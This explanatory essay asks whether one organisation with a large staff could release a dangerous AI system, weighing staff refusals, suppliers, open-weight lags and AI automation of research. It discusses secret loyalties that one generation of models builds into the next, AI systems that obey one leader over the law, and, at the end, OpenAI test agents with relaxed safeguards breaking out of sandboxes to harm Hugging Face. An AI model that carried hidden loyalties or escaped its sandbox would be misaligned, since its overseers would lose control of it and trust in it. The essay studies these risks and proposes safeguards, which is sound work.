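# Could a single actor with a large team deploy a dangerous AI system? The people it takes and the constraints in the way

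## The question, and the argument that large teams are a safeguard

Only a few organisations, which researchers call frontier developers, can train artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest current capability. Many researchers, and several of these developers, think such a system could do harm on a very large scale, through either misuse or unintended behaviour. Much may therefore depend on who decides to release it. Could one company, government or leader with a large staff build and release a dangerous AI system, and what would stand in the way?

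One common argument is that large teams are a safeguard, because nobody can build a dangerous AI system alone and enough of the thousands of people needed will refuse. Whether this is right depends partly on how its terms are defined.

A *single actor* is one organisation or leader that can decide to deploy an AI system without another organisation's consent, even if it employs thousands of people. A *dangerous AI system* is one that could cause mass casualties, large-scale damage or loss of human control, whether or not its makers believe it could.

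*Deployment* means putting a system to use, and its forms differ in how much outsiders can see. In *internal use*, the developer runs the system within its own organisation, whether or not it later releases the system. It can also give access to selected customers or to the public. Or it can release *open weights*, publishing the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. A developer can switch off a public service but cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

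A *constraint* is anything that makes deployment less likely by preventing, delaying or discouraging it. A *veto* is the power to stop a deployment, which most constraints do not give anyone. An engineer who resigns in protest is a constraint, but she has a veto only if the work cannot continue without her.

### Three kinds of actor

How effective a constraint is depends on why the actor would deploy the system. A malicious actor intends the harm, a mistaken actor wrongly believes the system is safe, and a pressured actor knows the risk and accepts it, typically because a rival seems close behind.

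In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts a clear case of a mistake from nuclear history. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists detonated a thermonuclear bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons and at most 8. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

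Bostrom illustrates the effect of pressure by altering an earlier episode. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb), worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance of ending all life on Earth, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might well have gone ahead.

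To tell whether actors are proceeding by mistake or under pressure, Bostrom asks whether they would still proceed if they could coordinate with their rivals. Mistaken actors would, because they believe the benefits exceed the costs, but pressured actors would rather everyone held off.

Big organisations seem less likely to intend harm on the largest scale. Émile Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, pointed out that anyone who wanted to exterminate humanity would have to want everyone else dead and place no value on surviving. That excludes most states and most political terrorists, who want to rule or change a world that still exists. Torres concluded that far more people could cause such a disaster by accident than would do so on purpose. But this argument applies only to extinction. A system can be dangerous well short of that, and states have often intended mass casualties.

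### Kelly's argument from cooperation

The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the argument from large teams its plainest form in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a blog post of 2012 that he later updated for AI. His target was the film villain who builds a doomsday machine alone in a cave. He rested his case on two premises:

1. Greater destructive power needs more cooperation. People are hard to kill, and the more of them someone wants to kill at once, the more complex the task becomes.
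2. More cooperation meets more social resistance, so the project has trouble finding people and money.

Kelly concluded, in what he called a theorem, that the power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time. He asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone, and they told him several hundred. The estimate was much the same for old methods such as fire, poison or sinking a boat as for machine guns and drones. He also went through a long list of rampage killers and found none who had killed more than a hundred people. He then extended the idea more tentatively to teams by dividing the deaths by the number of people involved.

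| Case | Deaths | People involved | Deaths per person involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone killer | up to several hundred | 1 | up to several hundred |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | about 3,000 | 19 hijackers | about 150 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 100,000 to 400,000 | 130,000 Manhattan Project workers | about 1 to 3 |

Kelly gave no sources for the death tolls or the workforce, and 400,000 is well above the usual estimates for the two cities. He noted that counting the leaders and supporters behind the hijackers would lower their ratio further.

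Kelly argued that someone who wants to make a lethal infection has to keep testing it, and cannot easily do that alone without killing himself or his family. He needs skilled colleagues and money, and Kelly thought both would bring resistance to the plan. How well the record of biological weapons supports this is a separate question. Kelly also thought it would not be easy to get around this resistance by turning existing technology into a weapon, as the hijackers did with airliners, because societies work to make their technologies hard to use for mass killing, for instance by keeping things that can explode far from homes.

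### Where the premises give way

The table's last column gives deaths per person involved, and a low ratio limits total deaths only if something also limits the size of the team. The atomic bombs killed at least thirty times as many people as the hijackings, even though their ratio was lower by a factor of about fifty or more. An organisation of 5,000 people that matched the hijackers' ratio would kill 750,000. Kelly's theorem about individuals could therefore be correct and still give no reassurance about a single actor with a large team.

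Kelly more or less conceded this. He considered the case of a whole country deciding to use technology to kill, and wrote, "That happens and it is called war." He added that the number killed per war has been falling, a finding he took from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He suspected that deaths per participant have been falling too, though he said he had not done the calculation. Even if he is right, a falling average death toll is weak evidence of the worst that one government could do.

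The Manhattan Project also fits poorly with the second premise. If cooperation on that scale leads to resistance, there should have been a great deal of it among the project's 130,000 people, yet they delivered the bomb. Historians generally hold that most of the workforce did not know what the plants were for, though the exact share is hard to establish. Those workers could not have refused on the grounds that they were helping to make a weapon.

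The scientists at the centre did know they were building an atomic bomb. Bostrom recounts that many of them justified the work by the danger of Nazi Germany getting the bomb first, then carried on after Germany's defeat. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, argued unsuccessfully for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area instead of a city. After the war many of the scientists favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then they had no control over nuclear policy. Some informed people, including eminent ones, did object, but they objected late and none of them had a veto.

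The strength of Kelly's safeguard depends on how many people can stop the project by refusing to work on it. Suppose that a project needs 500 people, that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, and that any one refusal stops the work. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so the safeguard is very strong on those assumptions. Now suppose that only 20 of the 500 both know enough to object and are impossible to replace. The chance that the project goes ahead rises to about 82 per cent. It rises further if the 20 share a cause, such as beating Germany, because they will then tend to stay or refuse together.

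The second premise therefore supports the argument only if people know what they are building, object to it, and can affect the outcome by objecting. The safeguard works best against a malicious actor, who must either deceive the staff or recruit people who share the aim. It works poorly against a mistaken actor, because if the leadership sincerely believes the system is safe, most of the staff probably believe it too, and a larger team only adds people with the same wrong belief. Staff of a pressured actor may see the risk clearly and still think that stopping would let someone worse take the lead. If large organisations are more prone to error and pressure than to malice, the safeguard is weakest in the cases most likely to arise.

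### Pinker's argument from engineering practice

Pinker offers a different reason for calm, which does not depend on anyone's conscience. In the *Steven Pinker* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from about the time of his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he cited an ordinary rule of engineering: "you don't implement a system with massive control before testing it." He argued that car makers include brakes even though the purpose of a car is to go fast, and that nobody puts an untested system in charge of a power plant. He thought the usual disaster stories contradict themselves, since they require people brilliant enough to build an AI that cures cancer but too stupid to specify that the cure should not kill the patients.

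This argument seems to complement Kelly's, which is weak on the mistaken actor, but Pinker attached a condition to it. If the culture of engineering changed radically, he said, "then I would worry", though he saw no signs of that. He also allowed that some engineers might be irresponsible and that law and regulation should hold them to their own standards. He made an exception for weapons. He called building nuclear weapons a massive mistake, and attributed it to the fear that the Nazis might build one first and the difficulty of stopping the programme once it had begun.

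That explanation describes an actor under pressure. Pinker rejected the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI because weapons exist to destroy things and AI does not. His reply counters the idea that AI developers are malicious, but it is much less effective against the idea that they are under pressure, because the fear that a rival will build the machine first has little to do with the machine's purpose.

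Testing has limits too. The Castle Bravo test itself did the damage. Engineers can usually try a bridge or a brake on a small scale, but they have to run an AI system to find out what it will do. Running a sufficiently capable system already carries some of the risk of internal use. The norm protects people only if the developer can contain the test and has the time and the will to act on a bad result.

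Pinker, in *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), repeated that AI would neither subjugate people nor wipe them out by accident, and described it as a tool that serves at our pleasure. His confidence came partly from experts who believed that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) had hit a wall, and that further advances would probably need explicit representations of knowledge. Deep learning has since advanced far beyond the limit he described, and its inner workings remain hard to interpret. His claim about engineers does not depend on that forecast, because it concerns how developers behave, and their conduct can support or refute it.

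### Cheap destruction, and people who would want it

Kelly's first premise, that greater destruction needs more cooperation, generalises from the technologies people have invented so far. Bostrom asks what reason there is to expect the pattern to continue. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. His thought experiment starts from Szilard's discovery but supposes that a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Before long, any inventive science student could have destroyed a city. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the secret would have leaked or someone abroad would have rediscovered it, and nobody could have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky, because nobody knew beforehand how difficult a bomb would be to make.

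From this he built the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

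The more harm each success does, the more cooperation it must require for such a world to be protected. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to produce one small nuclear device. Civilisation might well survive that. If the same five people could in a year produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years, so the need for a team of five would be far too little protection.

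Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Kelly would presumably answer, as he does to all such scenarios, that they are fictions so far. Both can be right. A thought experiment cannot establish that a cheap and catastrophic technology exists, and Kelly's survey of past killers cannot rule one out because it covers only the tools they had.

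The security writer Bruce Schneier contradicts Kelly's theorem in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, arguing that a single attacker or small group can cause more destruction than ever before. They differ partly because Kelly counts what lone killers have done, while Schneier describes what the available technology would let them do.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, lists groups that might want to use such a technology: apocalyptic terrorists who think the world must end to be saved, future ecoterrorists who see human extinction as the way to rescue the biosphere, and some negative utilitarians, who hold that morality consists in minimising suffering and might infer that nobody should exist to suffer. People with private grievances, such as school shooters, are another group. The two killers at Columbine High School in 1999 murdered 13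 people; Torres notes that all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the propane bombs had gone off. Even that outcome would have stayed within Kelly's hundreds, and the bombs failed, much as he would predict of amateurs working alone. Yet the two evidently wanted more deaths than they achieved, and poor equipment stopped them. Torres expects that limit to weaken as powerful technology becomes easier to obtain.

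Torres also gives an example in which nobody intends harm. If 500 people each had a button that would destroy civilisation, and each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance that at least one would do so within a decade would be over 99 per cent. This reverses the earlier calculation about the 500 staff. A large number of people makes disaster unlikely if the project needs everyone's consent, as Kelly assumes, but nearly certain if any one person can cause it, as Torres assumes.

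A single actor with a large team needs many people to help build the system, but perhaps only a few to decide to release it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, goes some way towards covering this case by proposing to combine the study of people who want catastrophe with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom". Kemp starts from who would be most responsible if a catastrophe occurred.

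### Kelly's reply about defence

When Kelly updated his post, he addressed the most obvious threat to his first premise, which is that cheap superhuman AI might do the work of the hundreds of helpers a villain would otherwise need. He accepted that this may become possible, but argued that as it does, society can use the same AI to identify, block and prevent the abuse.

This argument is reasonable when the attacker is a small group using a system that everyone else also has. The police, hospitals and software companies have far more people and money than a terrorist cell, so they should have the advantage when both sides have the same tools. But the argument depends on being able to defend against the particular harm without intolerable sacrifices. Bostrom doubts this is possible for nuclear weapons, against which there may be no protective technology.

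The reply is much weaker when the developer is the one who attacks or causes harm by mistake. A frontier developer has its newest system before anyone else does, and may be the only one that has it during internal use. Society would then have to defend itself with older systems or ask the developer for help. If the developer is wrong about the safety of its system, distributing more copies for defence could also spread the fault.

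## How many people and suppliers it takes to build and release a frontier system

A large team is a safeguard only to the extent that its members could stop the project. The number of people a frontier system takes depends on the task, and a handful could release a system that thousands may have helped to build.

| Group | Likely number at a large developer | What they can do by refusing |
|---|---|---|
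| People who build the system | hundreds to thousands | slow the work, if many refuse at once |
| People who understand its particular dangers | tens to hundreds | warn the others |
| People who must approve its release | one to a dozen or so | stop the release |
| People with access to the weights | tens to hundreds | very little, though any of them might leak the weights |
| People who could physically carry out a release | a handful | delay it until a colleague steps in |

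Only the number of builders is based on published figures. The other ranges are rough inferences from how such companies work, and a developer can change most of them by changing its own rules.

### The builders

OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tetley (2026) in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. The newspaper did not name its two sources. The figure for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is firmer because it comes from the registration statement the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

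Many of these people sell the product or support those who do. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs the companies advertised in early March. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent of the openings at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, while research made up 12 and 7 per cent. If the existing staff had the same mix, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315. These figures are a loose guide at best, because Denain and Hutcheson warn that vacancies are not the same as staff, and many engineers outside research also help build the systems. But the number of people who build the systems is probably well below the headcount, and Anthropic was already competing at the frontier when it employed fewer than a thousand people.

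Comparable figures for Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek are harder to find because, as *Trends in economic inputs to AI* explained in 2025, DeepMind was part of a larger company, xAI was not publicly traded, and DeepSeek was based in a country without strong reporting requirements. Even a good figure for DeepMind would leave out some support work that OpenAI's figure includes. *AI companies*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, points out that Google employees outside the AI division do this work for DeepMind, while OpenAI's own staff do it at OpenAI. xAI's figure, by contrast, may include work that other developers tend to outsource. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings there for people to produce or label training data.

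Author lists give a more direct count of builders, although each company decides whom to credit. Google named more than 3,000 people on its 2025 technical report for Gemini 2.5. DeepSeek named about 200 on its December 2024 report for DeepSeek-V3, including data annotators and business staff. The two systems were not equally capable, and DeepSeek could draw on methods that others had published. Still, about 200 people were enough to build a system close to the frontier.

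One engineer who refuses to build a system is very unlikely to stop it, because her employer can turn to hundreds of her colleagues. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic also already credits its own models with much of its growth in output per employee.

### Who knows, who decides and who holds the weights

Unlike most of the Manhattan Project's workers, staff at AI developers know what they are making, and they can read about its dangers in general terms. Anthropic warns investors in the first risk factor of its prospectus that its models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*).

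Far fewer people know the particular dangers of an unreleased system, mainly those who test it, those who secure it and the executives who read the test results. Management largely controls how many people know. Sharing the results with all staff could inform thousands of potential objectors within a day, while restricting access to the results, perhaps for sound security reasons, leaves fewer people able to object on good grounds.

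Even fewer people give formal approval, typically the chief executive, a group of senior staff or a committee of the board. They are the only people at the company with a real veto, apart from anyone whose skills or access the company cannot replace in time.

Unlike the other counts, the number of people with access to the weights increases the risk as it grows. The weights are files, and the engineers who train the model or run it for customers may need access to them, as may some data centre administrators. If 100 people could each copy the weights alone, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 10 per cent. A developer can lower that chance by requiring two people to approve any copying, or by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. The files for a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, so under such a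 limit a thief would need a long time to copy them and might be noticed.

In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public internet forum. Meta chose who received the model, but it could not make every recipient keep it private.

How many people a release takes depends on its form. For internal use, the system is already running, so an employee with access may only have to start a task. To launch a public service, a few engineers direct customers' requests to the new model, and others keep it running. Publishing open weights takes one person with the files and somewhere to upload them. An engineer who refuses to do any of this can delay it, but management will usually find someone else with the same permissions.

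### Suppliers who could refuse

Frontier developers also depend on other companies, which might refuse to cooperate even if the developer's staff do not refuse. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's report on its prospectus. It has large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, the chip companies AMD and Broadcom, and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. A supplier's leverage depends on when it refuses and how quickly the developer could replace it.

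Chip makers are the hardest to replace. Few companies can design chips for frontier training, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. The volumes are also very large. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. However, a chip maker loses most of its control once it delivers the chips. It could slow a developer's next system by refusing further orders, but it could not stop the developer from releasing a system that is already trained.

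Cloud and data-centre operators can act later in the process, because they can switch the machines off. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX gives some idea of their leverage. *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (Your AI Reference, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and SpaceX's full monthly rate would account for more than a third of that. Losing this capacity would hurt Anthropic, but 90 days is ample time to finish a release, and its other suppliers could make up part of the shortfall.

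These suppliers also have reasons not to interfere. Some own shares in Anthropic or will after the public offering, so they would lose a customer and part of their investment if they cut it off. Alphabet and Microsoft also develop AI themselves, and a rival that either company cut off in the name of safety might suspect commercial motives.

Cloud companies have nevertheless cut off customers over harm in other fields. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, saying Parler was failing to remove incitement to violence. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. In both cases the alleged harm was already public, and the customer brought in a tiny part of the supplier's revenue. A frontier developer about to release a new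 system is a much bigger customer, and the supplier may have no evidence yet that anything is wrong.

Electricity companies are less able to stop a dangerous system. They can delay a new data centre for years by being slow to connect it, but in many places the law requires them to serve anyone who pays, and they cannot tell from a meter what the chips are computing. Some data centres also generate their own power.

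Financiers have the most influence over a company that is short of money. OpenAI took $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It therefore needs more money from investors, who so far seem willing to provide it. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the new funding in November, a few months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The incident may have affected the price, but it did not stop the deal. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* attributed investors' unease about the AI boom that autumn to debt and doubts about quick returns.

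Anthropic depends less on new investors, at least for a while. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Leaving aside revenue and other costs, that would pay for more than three years of computing at the third-quarter rate. But Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, and if that continued, the money would last only a little over a year. Financiers can therefore limit the size of the next systems, but they cannot block a system that already exists, and a government that pays for its own programme does not need them.

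So a cloud operator that acted very quickly might stop a hosted service, if the developer had no spare capacity elsewhere. It is hard to see how any supplier could stop a determined developer from publishing weights, which takes little more than a copy of the files and an internet connection.

### Why later systems need fewer people

These counts apply to the first system with a given capability. The next developer to reach the same capability usually needs less money and fewer people, because researchers find ways to train with less computation, chips improve, and know-how spreads through papers and staff who change employers.

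A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers were likely to include rival developers training their models on Claude's responses.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that training efficiency improves fourfold each year, which would halve the computation needed every 6 months.

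Suppose the computation needed to train a capability for the first time costs $1 billion. If the amount of computation required halves every 8 months and its price stays the same, the cost two years later is $125 million. The cost is about $36 million if the requirement halves every 5 months, and about $305 million if it halves every 14 months. Cheaper chips would lower all three figures. A large company or most governments could afford any of these amounts, but an individual or a small group could not.

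### Open weights and the four-month lag

An actor who uses published weights doesn't have to train anything, so the remaining protection is the time between the first system with a capability and the first open-weight model that matches it.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.

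The lag in cyber capabilities may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months from its own tests, down from six to ten. The tests differ, so these estimates are compatible. They do not clearly show whether the lag is shrinking, since AISI's estimate fell while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly.

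A model can match another's test scores and still be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks, so the true lag in dangerous uses could be longer than the measured one. But once an open model is as capable as the older system, it may be easier to abuse than that system was. The Decoder noted that users can easily get around the safeguards on open models, because no company controls who has access.

The lag also depends on whether developers choose to publish their weights. It would start to grow at once if Z.ai and the other leading open-weight developers kept their best models closed, and it would fall to zero if a frontier developer published its newest weights.

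### One capability, from first training to a single user

Suppose a company with 5,000 staff trains the first system that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The company tests the system internally, then offers it as a monitored service. If current lags hold, events would go roughly as follows.

| Time | What has happened | Whose help someone needs to use the capability | Who could still refuse |
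|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The company trains and tests the system | hundreds of builders and a few executives | key staff, executives, suppliers |
| Release | The company sells monitored access | the company | the company and its cloud operator |
| 4 to 7 months later | Another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model | nobody, apart from a firm that rents out servers | the server firm, if it notices |
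| About a year after release | A comparable model fits on a home computer | nobody | nobody |

A company that releases a model but keeps it on its own servers can still watch for suspicious requests and close malicious customers' accounts. A developer that publishes its model for download loses that control. Perhaps 200 people worked on the model, and all of them may have hoped it would do good, but a malicious user can download it without asking any of them. The strongest open models are too big for an ordinary computer, so he would need to rent a server with several AI chips, typically for tens of dollars an hour. The firm that owns the server could turn him away, but it has no particular reason to look at what he is running.

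Once a model that runs on consumer graphics chips matches a frontier system, one person can use it without even a server firm, and the only supplier they need is the shop that sold the computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for these chips matched the performance of frontier AI within a year. The delay could be longer for difficult cyber work, because the finding concerned general performance and earlier models.

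Epoch AI has tested something close to the rented-server stage. In October 2026 its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox web browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Six skilled people wrote the report, so it is not evidence that a novice could do the same alone. But one person could easily afford this, and nobody at Z.ai had to approve the work.

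AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. It also sees some value in the lag, because defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If the lag is four to seven months, the defenders in Kelly's reply have roughly that long to find and repair the flaws that the new system can exploit.

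Open weights can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Others reply that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week. The Firefox experiment supports the second view, at least for software, because the model used the developers' published repairs to attack people who were still waiting for the update.

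## How AI reduces the number of people needed

Published weights let an outsider use a capability without help from the people who built it. AI may also let a developer work without many of its staff, because systems that write code, run experiments and check results can take over work that people do now. AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions with software tools, can do damage during testing, before anyone has proposed a release.

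### Leaders who no longer need people's consent

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that every ruler so far, even a dictator, has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have often declined to help with coups, and whistleblowers have made it harder for companies to get away with wrongdoing. The report also cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening, but the resignations made the order far more damaging to Nixon.

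Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could remove this dependence in three ways: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Under singular loyalty, a leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey the leader alone. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival seems threatening. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A leader might want such systems even without planning a coup, because obedience is also useful for ordinary purposes. A company's management, for example, might train its AI systems for engineering work to follow any legal instruction, and decide against further ethical limits because they would slow the work.

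An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while it works for one person. Planting such a loyalty today would take a lot of technical work, and the people doing it might talk. But a chief executive whose AI systems did the research could order one generation of systems to build the loyalty into the next without anyone else knowing. The loyalty might eventually reach systems that the army uses.

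Exclusive access gives a few people capabilities that nobody else can use. Developers already have access to their models months before the public does. For instance, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Many employees can now use these unreleased models because they need them for research. If AI did the research, executives could keep the newest systems to themselves and cite security as the reason.

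The argument assumes much more capable AI than existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote. The systems they describe surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. Robots that could replace an army still do not exist. Davidson and colleagues note that many industry leaders expected AI this capable within five or ten years, but also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI was between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition.

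Releasing a dangerous system requires much less than a coup, because a leader needs to control only one organisation rather than soldiers, officials and communications across a country. If AI could do most of a developer's technical work, even if it could do nothing else, the leader would no longer need many of the people who might refuse to help.

In the earlier example of a 500-person project that any one refusal could stop, the project had a 0.7 per cent chance of going ahead. If AI replaces all but 50 of the staff, the chance rises to about 61 per cent, and with only 5 people left it is about 95 per cent. Real projects can usually survive a few refusals, so the chance with all 500 people would be much higher than 0.7 per cent, and replacing them with AI would remove less of a safeguard.

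### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security measures or build a secret loyalty into a model. They also say that several people should have to approve any use of a model that lacks these limits, even when a senior executive asks for it, and that different teams should control different stages of development. Governments, they argue, should buy military AI from more than one company, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup.

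They also want independent auditors to search for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data and the model's inner workings. That access could be decisive. In an experiment they cite, by Marks and colleagues (2025), teams with the training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

Another proposal is to let many employees, auditors and officials use the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. A monitored service would allow this without giving any of them the weights.

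Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they argue that other powerful people would resist some of the removals and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. This is somewhat reassuring about ambitious leaders, but less so about a leader under pressure from a rival, who may not want power but may drop a safeguard simply because it takes time.

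### How far AI has replaced staff

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, so "leads" overstates Claude's independence. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

With AI, some large tasks now need few people. In July 2026 the software engineer Jarred Sumner described an AI port (a conversion of existing software to a new language or platform) of 535,496 lines of code that took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour, 40 hours a week, would take about six months, so a lone supervisor has to rely mainly on automated checks. But ports suit AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do.

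The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the constraint on Anthropic's work. It relates this to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If review used to take a fifth of the total time, the company could work at most five times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly.

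A company in a race will therefore want AI to do the reviewing as well. That would save time, but human reviewers are among the people most likely to notice that a colleague or a model has added something dangerous. Without them, a small group could change a system with little chance of anyone else noticing.

In one of Anthropic's scenarios for where this might lead, people still direct the work, but a company of 100 people does what would have taken 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic believes it is on this path.

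There is also good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme without many people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on the model's capabilities and safety, found no sustained twofold acceleration. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

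Original research seems especially hard to hand over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which models try to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were close to the maximum score. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are very little evidence, though they fit the pattern that AI is better at work with a known answer.

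Almost all measurements from inside companies come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and voluntary. METR, which tests AI systems and studies their risks, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR doubted the report's staff surveys because people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

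So far AI has increased what staff produce without reducing their numbers, as Anthropic's rapid hiring shows. This is only partly reassuring, because a single project can come to need fewer people even as the company grows. A chief executive could assign a sensitive project to ten trusted people with plenty of computing power, and most of the other 5,000 employees might never hear of it.

### The Hugging Face incident

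In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI harmed another company, although nobody had decided to release the main model involved. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and relaxed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

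OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to a research model that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI's technical report adds that only a few staff used this model, which the company had trained to be highly persistent. A publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, though OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards.

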